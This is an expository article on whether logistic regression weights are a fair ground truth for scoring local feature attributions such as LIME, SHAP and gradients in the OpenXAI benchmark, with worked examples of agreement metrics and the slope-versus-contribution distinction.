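# Logistic regression weights as ground truth for local explanations

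## Logistic regression, local explanations and the need for a reference

Feature attribution methods, such as the widely used LIME and SHAP, explain a machine learning model's prediction for one input by giving each input feature a score meant to measure how much it mattered to that prediction. These scores are hard to check because for most models nobody knows the right answer. One common check, used by the benchmark OpenXAI, is to apply the methods to a model simple enough for a person to read, usually a logistic regression, and compare the scores with the model's weights. A logistic regression has only one set of weights, so every input's scores are compared with the same weights. Critics object that this is the wrong test for methods that explain inputs one at a time.

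### The model

Logistic regression predicts the probability that something belongs to one of two classes, for example that a product review is positive rather than negative. One row of data is an instance, written x, with feature values x_1 to x_d. The model has one weight for each feature, w_1 to w_d, and a constant b, the intercept. It multiplies each feature value by its weight, adds the products to the intercept, and puts the sum z through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

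z = b + w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Training sets the intercept and the weights to the values that best fit the data, and they stay fixed afterward. The weight vector w contains the weights but not the intercept.

If p is the probability of the positive class, the odds are p/(1−p), and the sum z equals their logarithm, log(p/(1−p)), called the log odds. Logistic regression is thus a linear model of the log odds. Raising feature j by one unit adds w_j to the log odds, whatever the other features are, and multiplies the odds by e^(w_j). The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* fits such a model to predict the sex of Chinstrap penguins from body measurements. The weight for bill length is −0.53 per millimetre, so each extra millimetre multiplies the odds that the bird is female by 0.59 if everything else stays the same.

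A weight has a fixed effect on the log odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

### Local and global explanations

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, showing how much each feature mattered. A local explanation is an attribution for the prediction on one instance. A global explanation is one attribution for the model over all instances. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, gives the weights of a linear model as an example of a global explanation and notes that each instance can have its own local explanation.

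The case for local explanations is older than LIME and SHAP. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a nonlinear classifier to recognise points inside a triangle from their two coordinates. Both coordinates are equally important over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the class depends almost entirely on one coordinate, while along the hypotenuse and at the corners it depends on both. They found a similar pattern in a nonlinear classifier that separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. *Iris setosa* has a smaller petal area than *Iris versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has a larger one, so the same measurements count in opposite directions for different flowers, and their effects could cancel out when averaged over all the flowers.

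The words "local" and "global" also have a second meaning in this literature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call an attribution local if it describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, and global if it describes the effect of each feature relative to some baseline input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same definitions and warns that other authors use the terms differently. Both kinds of attribution explain a single prediction, so both are local explanations in the more common usage, which Akhavan Rahnama also follows.

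### Six explanation methods

Four of the methods that researchers commonly test on logistic regression need the model's derivatives. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes when each feature moves slightly from its current value. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the absolute size of the gradient to mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the method of that name, which adds random noise to each of many copies of the instance and averages their gradients. They had found that an image network's gradient can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person.

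Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's value. According to Ancona and colleagues, it was originally meant to make image heatmaps sharper. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes it as a remedy for saturation, where a feature has had a large effect on the output but the gradient has since fallen to near zero. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate saturation with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a comparison point r (called the "baseline" in most papers) to the instance x, and multiplies each feature's average by x_j − r_j. The scores add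 up to the difference between the output at x and the output at r.

LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, so they can explain any model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates altered versions of the instance, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The small model's coefficients are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the average prediction and measures how the expected prediction changes as each feature's value becomes known. The change can depend on the order in which the values become known, so SHAP averages over all orders.

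### Why explanations are hard to check

People use local explanation methods because they cannot see which features a complex model uses, and this also makes the explanations hard to check. Akhavan Rahnama describes this as a contradiction. Ideally, every instance would come with true importance scores, but if anyone could extract these scores from a model, it would not be a black box and nobody would need the explanation.

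Researchers have often resorted to judging explanations by eye. Smilkov and colleagues, who noted that no ground truth existed for their heatmaps, inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Ancona and colleagues object that people who judge this way will favour explanations that match their own expectations over those that match the model.

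A correct explanation of a classifier can look wrong to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. A correct explanation of it highlights the snow, but a judge who expects to see ears and a muzzle would mark that explanation as a failure.

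Automatic tests don't rely on human judgment, but they have trouble identifying the cause of a bad result. One popular test alters the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score could drop only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. They report that they could not think of an empirical test that separates the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty explanation method. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem.

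Sundararajan and colleagues responded by listing properties that any good attribution should have and deriving a method from them. These properties narrow the choice of method but do not settle it, even for a function that anyone can understand completely, such as the one that returns the smaller of x_1 and x_2. At the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the comparison point, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for the output to x_1, while SHAP's averaging over orders gives half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

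### A model that people can read

Logistic regression seems to avoid the blame problem. The explanation method can treat the model as a black box, using only its outputs or gradients, while the tester reads the weights. If the explanation then disagrees with what the model is known to do, the tester can blame the explanation. Akhavan Rahnama sorts the existing tests into categories, from deleting features to asking human subjects, and concludes that only tests on interpretable models avoid the problem.

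A small logistic regression serves as a test case for explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Nobody needs these methods to understand the model, since, as Lundberg and Lee write, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early version of such a test. They trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree on each of two collections of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, and limited both models to at most ten features per review. They knew which features each model had used, so they could count how many an explanation recovered. LIME recovered more than 90% on average for both kinds of model on both collections. This is good evidence that LIME finds the features a sparse model uses. But every recovered feature counts equally, so an explanation could score perfectly and still rank the features in the wrong order.

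To grade the order or size of an explanation's scores, a tester needs reference scores, meaning a full attribution to treat as correct, and not just a list of features. The weight vector is an obvious candidate because it has one number per feature. Simonyan and colleagues state that in a linear model the magnitude of the weights defines the importance of the corresponding pixels. Teaching slides from Stanford make much the same point about logistic regression, using a sentiment classifier with a weight of +10 for "awesome", −10 for "abysmal" and −2 for "mediocre". Smilkov and colleagues, however, take a feature's contribution in a linear model to be the product w_j x_j.

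### Two instances

A small example is enough to show why the choice matters. Suppose a logistic regression has three features, each between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5, and that training has produced this model:

log odds = −1 + 2x_1 − x_2 + 0.5x_3

The intercept is −1 and the weight vector is (2, −1, 0.5). Consider two instances, A and B:

| Instance | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
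| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.95 | about 0.28 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | about 0.67 |

For A the sum is −1 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.45 = −0.95, and for B it is −1 + 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. With the usual probability cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies A as negative and B as positive.

The equation fully specifies how the model reaches these two predictions. Its largest weight is on x_1, which is near the bottom of its range in A and near the top in B. What is the correct attribution for A, and is it the same as for B?

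## How the weights are used as ground truth

The usual test gives A and B the same answer: the correct attribution is the weight vector, (2, −1, 0.5). To run the test, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Train a logistic regression, keeping some data aside as a test set.
2. Read off the weight vector w.
3. Run an explanation method on each test instance.
4. Score how closely each explanation agrees with w.
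5. Average the scores over the test set.

When the model's weights, w, serve as ground truth, they are called the weight reference. Each explanation method gets an average score for how well its explanations agree with w, but this score also depends on how the researcher scales the data, which output the weights belong to, and how the score measures agreement.

### The OpenXAI benchmark

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) introduced an open-source benchmark that automates these steps. Its revised version has seven real datasets and one synthetic one, each with a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network.

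| Dataset | Rows | Features | What the model predicts | Accuracy of the logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 5,000 | 20 | an artificial label | 81.76% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | good or bad credit risk | 64.00% |
| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | repayment of a home equity credit line | 72.35% |
| Adult Income | 45,222 | 13 | income above $50,000 | 83.25% |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 7 | violent crime if released on bail | 85.26% |
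| Give Me Some Credit | 102,209 | 10 | financial distress within two years | 93.79% |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | 768 | 8 | diabetes | 69.48% |
| Framingham Heart Study | 3,658 | 15 | heart disease | 80.19% |

By default, the software puts a random 80% of the rows in the training set and the rest in the test set. It applies min-max scaling, which subtracts a feature's lowest value and divides by its range, so the values run from 0 to 1. A weight then gives the change in the log odds between the feature's lowest and highest values. Without scaling, the weights would depend on the units. For example, measuring a feature in grams instead of kilograms would divide its weight by 1,000. Scaling can therefore change which feature has the largest weight, and so change the ground truth used in the test.

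Agarwal and colleagues train each model for 100 passes through the data and keep the version with the best test accuracy, subject to some limits. Choosing the version this way slightly inflates the accuracy figures, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison with w, because the weights come from the same version that the methods explain. An explanation of the German Credit model can be correct even though the model is right only 64% of the time, as with the classifier that looked for snow.

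The benchmark then applies all six explanation methods described earlier, plus a baseline that gives each feature a random score, to the first 1,000 test instances of each dataset. Some test sets are smaller than that, since a fifth of the Pima data is about 154 instances and a fifth of German Credit is 200.

Agarwal and colleagues compare the explanations with the "coefficients of logistic regression models", but they define this ground truth only in an appendix. In the body of the paper, they introduce the agreement scores as comparisons with ground truth from their synthetic data, where they decided in advance which features determine the label. Yet they also report these scores for the real datasets, which they describe as having no ground-truth explanations. For the neural networks, which have no such list of coefficients, they report only scores that don't require a ground truth.

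### Which weights to read

Reading off w is harder if the software gives a two-class model two outputs, as neural network libraries often do. Each class then has its own sum, z_0 or z_1, and its own row of weights. The probability of the positive class is

p = e^(z_1) / (e^(z_0) + e^(z_1)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_1 − z_0)))

The log odds are therefore z_1 − z_0, and w is the positive class's row of weights minus the negative class's row. Suppose the positive row is (0.5, −0.6, 0.4) and the negative row is (−1.5, 0.4, −0.1). The difference is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights of the earlier example model. A researcher who used only the positive row would wrongly conclude that x_2 matters most, when x_1 does. A single row also has no fixed meaning, because adding the same numbers to both rows leaves every probability unchanged.

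The explanation also has to be for the same class as w. The model classifies A as negative, so if the software explains the predicted class, an explanation that recovers the weights exactly would be (−2, 1, −0.5) for A and (2, −1, 0.5) for B. Every sign in A's explanation would then count as wrong when compared with w, even though the explanation describes the model correctly.

### Six ways to score agreement

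OpenXAI takes its six agreement scores from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which did not use the weights. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists about when they would say that two explanations of the same prediction disagree, and turned the answers into formulas. The data scientists looked at which features ranked highest, the order and signs of those features, and how the features they cared about ranked against each other. The formulas therefore use only the order and signs of the features' scores.

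Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods only with one another, even when the model was a logistic regression and they could have read its weights. Their formulas are symmetric and treat neither explanation as correct. In OpenXAI, Agarwal and colleagues replaced one of the two explanations with the weights, w, so that the formulas measured the other explanation's error. Later papers sometimes credit Krishna and colleagues with the whole test. For example, *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies for using the coefficients as ground truth.

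The test was still in use in 2025. Rawal and colleagues criticise it and propose an alternative, but they also run it for comparison on four of OpenXAI's datasets, using the coefficients as the reference for every instance.

Four of the six scores use only the top K features, the K with the largest scores in absolute value. The other two use all d features. In the table, e is the explanation. The last column gives the average score of an explanation whose order and signs are random.

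| Score | Definition | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | number of features in the top K of both e and w, divided by K | K/d |
| Rank agreement | the same, but counting only features that also have the same rank in both | 1/d |
| Sign agreement | the same as feature agreement, but counting only features that also have the same sign in both | K/(2d) |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, but counting only features with both the same rank and the same sign | 1/(2d) |
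| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of features that e and w put in the same order | 1/2 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones | 0 |

If there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

1 − 6(D_1² + … + D_d²) / (d(d² − 1))

where D_j is the difference between feature j's rank in e and its rank in w.

The last column matters when reading published results. On the HELOC data, which has 23 features, a pairwise rank agreement of 0.6 is only slightly better than guessing, while a rank agreement of 0.6 is about 14 times what guessing would achieve. Because the scales differ, Rawal and colleagues standardise the results for each score before plotting them together. This makes the scores easier to compare but hides how good the agreement was, so the best method can score well above the others and still agree poorly with the weights.

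### A worked example

Suppose an explanation method returns (1.1, −1.4, 0.2) for instance A. In absolute size, the explanation ranks x_2 first, x_1 second and x_3 third. The weights (2, −1, 0.5) rank x_1 first, x_2 second and x_3 third. So the explanation has all the signs right but the top two features in the wrong order. The four top-K scores are:

| Score | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
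| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

At K = 1 the two lists share no features, because one contains only x_2 and the other only x_1. At K = 2 they contain the same two features in the opposite order. At K = 3 feature agreement has to be 1, since both lists contain every feature. If the explanation had +1.4 for x_2 instead of −1.4, feature agreement and rank agreement would stay the same, but sign agreement would fall to 1/2 at K = 2 and 2/3 at K = 3.

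The rank differences are 1, −1 and 0, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. The explanation orders two of the three pairs correctly, so the pairwise rank agreement is 2/3.

These last two numbers depend on ranking by absolute size. If the features are ranked by signed value instead, with the most positive first, the explanation and the weights both give the order x_1, x_3, x_2, so both scores rise to 1. Krishna and colleagues note that the top K features are usually chosen by absolute size, but their definition of rank correlation does not specify which ranking to use. Agarwal and colleagues repeat the definition without specifying it either.

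One published result suggests that OpenXAI ranks features by absolute size. Agarwal and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.047 for gradient times input on the Pima data. With signed rankings, a model with weights of both signs would tend to show a clearly positive correlation. Feature values are not negative after min-max scaling, so each feature's gradient times input score is zero or has the same sign as its weight. The rankings by weight and by score would therefore both put positively weighted features above negatively weighted ones.

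Ties can also change the result. Pairwise rank agreement assigns a pair of features the value 1 if the first is more important than the second, and 0 otherwise, so a tie gets the same value as "the second is more important". If an explanation gives x_1 and x_2 equal scores, it disagrees with the example weights about that pair, but it would agree if the dataset listed x_2 before x_1. Ties are likely in German Credit, whose 20 features become 60 columns because each category of a feature such as marital status gets its own column of zeros and ones. Gradient times input gives a score of exactly zero to every column that is zero for the input being explained, so those columns all tie.

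### Combining the scores

Agarwal and colleagues write that, to avoid choosing one value of K, they average each top-K score over the test instances for every possible K, plot the averages against K, and report the area under the curve. In the worked example, the area under straight lines joining the three feature agreement values is 1.5 out of a possible 2, or 0.75. The same calculation for rank agreement gives about 0.08, so reversing two features lowers the rank agreement score much more than the feature agreement score.

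The published figures don't fit this description. A random explanation has an expected feature agreement of K/d, so its average over all values of K should be slightly above one half. Agarwal and colleagues report much lower values for their random baseline:

| Dataset | Features | Expected if K covers all features | Expected if K stops at a quarter | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 23 | 0.522 | 0.152 | 0.149 |
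| Adult Income | 13 | 0.538 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| Framingham | 15 | 0.533 | 0.167 | 0.168 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 0.525 | 0.150 | 0.155 |
| Pima | 8 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.154 |

The numbers match an area computed only up to a quarter of the features, rounded up. The Pima figure is a little low, but its standard error is 0.02 because the test set is small. OpenXAI lets users set K as a fraction of the number of features, so a setting of one quarter would explain the results.

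If so, the four top-K scores on HELOC reflect only the six most important features, while rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement use all 23. An explanation that gets the top six right but puts the other 17 in the wrong order could do very well on the top-K scores and only moderately well on the other two.

Averaging over instances also loses information. If a method's explanations have a rank correlation of 0.5 for instance A and 1 for instance B, its average is 0.75, the same as that of a method that scores 0.75 on every instance in a larger model. Agarwal and colleagues print a standard error next to each average, which shows how precisely the test instances determine it. The standard error doesn't cover differences between training runs, because each dataset has only one trained logistic regression.

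### Choosing a similarity measure

All six scores ignore how large the numbers in an explanation are, beyond their order. A researcher could instead use Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the explanation and the reference, where smaller is better. Another option is cosine similarity, which measures whether the two point in the same direction and ignores their length. The choice can decide which explanation wins. Suppose the reference is (0.32, 0.20, 0.42) and there are two candidates:

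| Explanation | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.31, 0.43) | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| (0.05, 0.01, 0.10) | 0.46 | 0.95 | 1 |

The first explanation is close to the reference on two features but overstates the middle one just enough to rank it second instead of third. The second explanation ranks the features correctly, but its values are all far too small. The first scores better on distance and cosine similarity, while the second scores better on rank correlation.

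Distance is a poor choice when a method's scores are in different units from the weights. The weights describe changes in the log odds, but a method may explain the probability instead. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times w. For instance A, where p is about 0.28, that gives roughly (0.40, −0.20, 0.10). This gradient is proportional to the weights, but its distance from them is 1.83. The explanation (1.1, −1.4, 0.2) puts the features in the wrong order, but it would score better because its distance is only 1.03. Cosine similarity and the six agreement scores all correctly rank the gradient higher.

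Rank correlation has a different weakness, which is that it penalises every swap of features with adjacent ranks equally. For a model with weights (2, −1, 0.02, 0.01), an explanation that swaps the two tiny weights gets a rank correlation of 0.8, and so does one that swaps the sizes of the two large weights, giving (1, −2, 0.02, 0.01). The first mistake hardly matters, but the second is serious. Euclidean distance reflects this difference, at 0.01 for the first mistake and 1.41 for the second. The top-K scores also help if K is small, since the first mistake doesn't affect them at K = 2.

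Rawal and colleagues object that the agreement scores discard information about size. In their example, a model has two features with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and every explanation that gives both features positive values and the first a larger one gets the same agreement score. They call it absurd that this score would not change if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, where the first feature has nearly all the influence, or 0.99 and 0.98, where the two are almost equal. The objection is sound, but it applies to the agreement scores, not to the use of the weights as ground truth, because cosine similarity would distinguish these cases while still using the weights as the reference.

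Checking order and sign is a reasonable minimum for comparing methods that produce numbers on different scales. When a method is supposed to return each feature's effect on the log odds in the same units as w, the researcher can also check the numerical values.

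## Why every instance gets the same reference, and whether that is a fault

The weight reference gives A and B the same scores, (2, −1, 0.5), although the two instances have very different feature values and the model puts them in different classes. The scores match because logistic regression applies the same weights to every instance. Whether this is a fault in the test depends on what the explanation method measures.

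### The slope is the same everywhere

The slope of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature rises and the others stay fixed. In a logistic regression, raising x_j by a small amount h adds w_j h to the log odds z, so

∂z/∂x_j = w_j

The right-hand side contains no feature values, so the slope is the same at A, at B and at every other point. The gradient of the log odds is the list of all d slopes, so it is w for every instance.

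The probability p is a curved function of z, so its slopes do vary. At any point, p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z, which gives

∂p/∂x_j = p(1 − p) w_j

| Instance | p | p(1 − p) | Gradient of the log odds | Gradient of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.20 | (2, −1, 0.5) | (0.40, −0.20, 0.10) |
| B | 0.67 | 0.22 | (2, −1, 0.5) | (0.44, −0.22, 0.11) |

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and multiplies every weight equally. It changes the length of the gradient but not its direction, so the signs and the ranking stay the same. For both instances, x_1 has twice the effect of x_2 and four times the effect of x_3. The factor peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

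The same reasoning covers any output that depends on the features only through z. For example, the logarithm of p has slopes (1 − p)w_j. The probability of the negative class has slopes −p(1 − p)w_j, so the signs all reverse but the order of the sizes stays the same. With any of these outputs, the feature with the steepest slope for A also has the steepest slope for B.

In a logistic regression with two features, the points with a probability of 0.5 form a straight line, and the points with any other fixed probability form a parallel line. At every point, the output rises fastest perpendicular to these lines, in the direction of w. The nonlinear classifier that Baehrens and colleagues trained on a triangle has a boundary with corners, so the direction of fastest rise changes from place to place.

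### What the test cannot detect

Two consequences follow from the algebra alone, without any experiment.

The first is that a method can score perfectly without looking at the instances it explains. Such a method is easy to build, even for someone who can't read the weights. For the example model, it needs the log odds at four points:

| Input | Log odds | Change from all zeros |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1 | |
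| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The changes equal the weights, so the method returns (2, −1, 0.5) for every instance in the test set. It gets the highest possible value on all six agreement scores, as well as a cosine similarity of 1 and a Euclidean distance of 0. OpenXAI, by Agarwal and colleagues, includes a baseline that gives random scores but lists no baseline that gives every instance the same scores.

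The method's perfect result is fair in one sense, because (2, −1, 0.5) is the gradient of the log odds at every instance. But the result is no evidence that the method could adapt to instances whose gradients differ. A method that copied one gradient to every point would be wrong about most points on the triangle classifier, but a test on logistic regression can't distinguish it from a method that computes the gradient at each point.

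The other consequence is that shuffling the explanations among the instances leaves the average score unchanged. Write e_1 to e_n for the explanations of n instances, and s for the score that compares an explanation with the reference. The average is

[s(e_1, w) + s(e_2, w) + … + s(e_n, w)] / n

Each term in the sum of agreement scores depends on an explanation and on the weights w, but not on the instance. If a researcher shuffles the explanations so that each is paired with the wrong instance, only the order of the terms changes. The sum, the standard error, the median and the whole distribution of scores stay the same. This is true for any measure of agreement, whether the explanations are good or bad.

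Suppose a method returns the terms that the model adds to the intercept, which are (0.2, −0.6, 0.45) for A and (1.8, −0.2, 0.1) for B. By absolute size, A's explanation ranks x_2 first, x_3 second and x_1 third, while B's ranks the features in the same order as the weights. The average rank correlations are:

| Reference | Explanations with the right instances | Explanations swapped |
|---|---|---|
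| The weights | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each instance's own terms | 1 | −0.5 |

A's explanation scores −0.5 against the weights and B's scores 1, even if the two explanations are swapped between the instances. A reference that differs between A and B reveals the swap.

A small exception arises when the software explains the predicted class and the researcher flips the weights to match. The reference is then w for positive predictions and −w for negative ones, so moving an explanation from a positive prediction to a negative one changes the scores that use signs. Both consequences still hold within each predicted class.

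### The objection that the reference is global

Agarwal and colleagues describe the methods they benchmark as local explanation methods, and the ground truth in their synthetic data can vary between instances. They generate well-separated clusters of points and randomly choose which features influence the label in each cluster. Instances in the same cluster share a ground truth, which can differ from that of other clusters. But for a logistic regression, they use one ground truth for the whole dataset.

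Akhavan Rahnama calls using the same reference for every instance a major drawback, and considers the weights a baseline for global explanations rather than local ones. The criticism is based on the expectation that instances with substantially different feature values and predictions will have different correct attributions. A and B differ in both respects, so on this view they should not share a reference.

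Local explanations can be unique to each instance, but the argument's conclusion, that the best ground truth therefore needs to include something specific to each instance, does not follow. A local method must be able to give different answers where the model behaves differently, but its answers don't have to differ where the model behaves the same way.

An example that Akhavan Rahnama uses to support the criticism also shows its limits. The example uses a logistic regression trained on 1,000 points generated from the rule 2x_0 − x_1 with some noise. An arrow at each point shows the scores an evaluation would treat as correct there. OpenXAI's arrows are all identical because they are the model's weights. But the arrows of Seneca-RC, a generator of synthetic data that supplies its own ground truth, are all identical too.

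For each instance, Seneca-RC finds the nearest point on the model's decision boundary and takes the derivative, at that point, of the formula that generated the data. The derivative could differ between instances if the formula were nonlinear, but here the formula is linear, so its derivative is the same everywhere. A local calculation can therefore give every instance the same reference, so identical references don't prove that someone has used a global explanation by mistake.

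Akhavan Rahnama prefers a reference that multiplies each weight by the feature's value, partly because it gives different instances different scores. Variation alone is a poor reason to prefer a reference, since random numbers would also vary. A better reason would be that the scores measure what the explanation method is meant to measure.

### Local contextualization

Rawal and colleagues turn the objection into a principle they call local contextualization. They argue that explanations should depend on the instance, and that an evaluation should not always prefer the same explanation when the instance changes, because a model does not always behave the same way across the data. They write that using one reference for a whole model clearly violates this principle, because it rewards a global explanation over local explanations that differ between instances.

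Their reason holds for most models, but not for the slopes of a logistic regression, which are the same at every data point. Their point about what the test can establish is stronger. By the shuffling argument, comparing an explanation with w gives no information about whether the explanation belongs to its instance.

The figure they offer as evidence shows instead that many different explanations get the same agreement score. It plots these scores for the model with weights 0.7 and 0.3 discussed earlier, with one axis for each feature's score in the explanation, and the identical scores appear as large areas of uniform colour. Rawal and colleagues conclude that this violates local contextualization.

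But the instance doesn't appear anywhere in the plots. They show what happens when the explanation changes, while the principle concerns what happens when the instance changes. The plots show that the scores are coarse, which is a different fault from having a constant reference. Either fault can occur without the other:

- **Constant but not coarse.** Suppose the reference is (0.7, 0.3) and a researcher measures Euclidean distance. The explanations (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) get the same agreement scores, but their distances are 0.14 and 0.28. Distance separates them, yet the best explanation is still (0.7, 0.3) for every instance.
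- **Coarse but not constant.** Suppose a researcher compares each explanation with the instance's own terms, using rank agreement. Many explanations of A would still tie, but the ones that do best for A would differ from the ones that do best for B.

A finer score would therefore remove the areas of uniform colour but not the violation of local contextualization. To satisfy that principle, a researcher has to change the reference or use a reference-free test, such as the one Rawal and colleagues propose.

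### Two questions about a feature

The strongest defence of the weights is that they are the right answer to one question about an instance, the slope question: how much would the output change if this feature changed by a small amount? For the log odds, the answer is w_j per unit at every instance. This also holds for large changes. If x_1 has a weight of 2, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 1.6 to the log odds of A.

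*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) explains that many methods attribute locally because, in a complex network, it is hard to say that a given pixel always contributes similarly to the output. The survey notes that a linear model's coefficients are its partial derivatives, and therefore its global attribution. The same coefficients are thus correct both locally and globally. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) likewise describes them as a natural attribution for a linear model.

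The contribution question is how much this feature's actual value added to this output, relative to some comparison point r. The answer depends on the instance even when the model is linear. A road that climbs at a steady 5% has the same slope at kilometre 3 and kilometre 7, but a driver has gained 150 metres of height by the first and 350 metres by the second. The weights are like the slope, and the contributions are like the height gained.

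Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model of someone's capital after ten years, based on two investments:

capital = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2

The person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, so the model predicts $115,000.

| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Slope: return on one more dollar | $1.05 | $10 |
| Contribution: share of the predicted capital, compared with investing nothing | $105,000 | $10,000 |

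(The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, but 10 × 1,000 is 10,000, and only $10,000 gives the stated total.) The second investment is the better choice for the next dollar, but most of the money came from the first. These two rankings are opposite and both are correct, so an explanation method that correctly reports contributions would fail a test against the weights.

Ancona and colleagues also write that the two kinds of attribution "only converge when the model is linear". They prove that several methods of calculating contributions give the same result on a linear model. The quotation can't mean that slopes and contributions become equal, since the two rank the features in opposite orders in their own linear example.

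### The same vector, called both local and global

The dispute is harder to follow because the two meanings of "local" and "global" described earlier give the weight and the contribution opposite names.

| | The weight w_j | The contribution w_j x_j |
|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues | local | global |
| Akhavan Rahnama | global | local |

Akhavan Rahnama calls the weight global because it is the same for every instance, and treats the contribution as local because it changes with the instance. For Ancona and colleagues, the weights are the local attribution, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients are global. Each usage is consistent, but the complaint that OpenXAI judges local explanations by a global one only makes sense in Akhavan Rahnama's usage.

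Changing the vocabulary therefore can't settle whether the weights are a fair reference. That depends on whether the explanation method and the reference measure the same thing. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* recommends comparing the two kinds of attribution separately, because they capture subtly different aspects of a model. Ranking both kinds in a single table by their closeness to w goes against this recommendation.

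### Which methods measure slopes

The gradient measures slopes by definition, and SmoothGrad averages them, so the weights are a suitable reference for both. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP measure contributions.

LIME is harder to classify. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) group its coefficients with the gradient, because LIME fits a linear function to a neighbourhood of points around the instance. For text, however, LIME represents each word as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A word's coefficient therefore describes the difference between having the word and removing it, which is closer to a contribution.

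A proof by Taimeskhanov and Garreau shows why methods designed to measure contributions can't simply return the weights. They consider methods with three properties, taken from the work on Integrated Gradients:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the output at the instance and the output at the comparison point.
- **Sensitivity.** A feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
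- **Linearity.** The explanation of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their explanations.

On a smooth model, any method with these properties returns the gradient multiplied by the distance from the comparison point, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so the remainder is zero and the method must return the contributions.

The weights fail completeness in the example model. With all zeros as the comparison point, the log odds rise by 0.05 for A and by 1.7 for B, but the weights add up to 1.5 for both. A method designed to satisfy completeness therefore could not return the weights here. Contributions equal weights only if every feature with a nonzero weight is exactly one unit above the comparison point, as when the features are words and all of them are present.

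### Testing SHAP against slopes

Enouen and Liu argue that much of the work on explanations confuses two readings of a linear model. One treats the coefficients as something like a gradient. The other, which they call the height interpretation, treats the output as a sum of separate amounts. They argue that the height interpretation is correct for SHAP and that "gradient-like tests for SHAP are ill-posed".

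Enouen and Liu were responding to other tests, not to the comparison with logistic regression weights. One checks whether the output can change by more than a set amount when a feature moves within a small interval. Another checks whether raising a feature gives a higher output, on average, than lowering it. Enouen and Liu object that these tests concern a whole neighbourhood, whereas a SHAP value describes a single point. Their objection applies equally to using the weights w as a reference, since w is the slope of a logistic regression throughout every neighbourhood.

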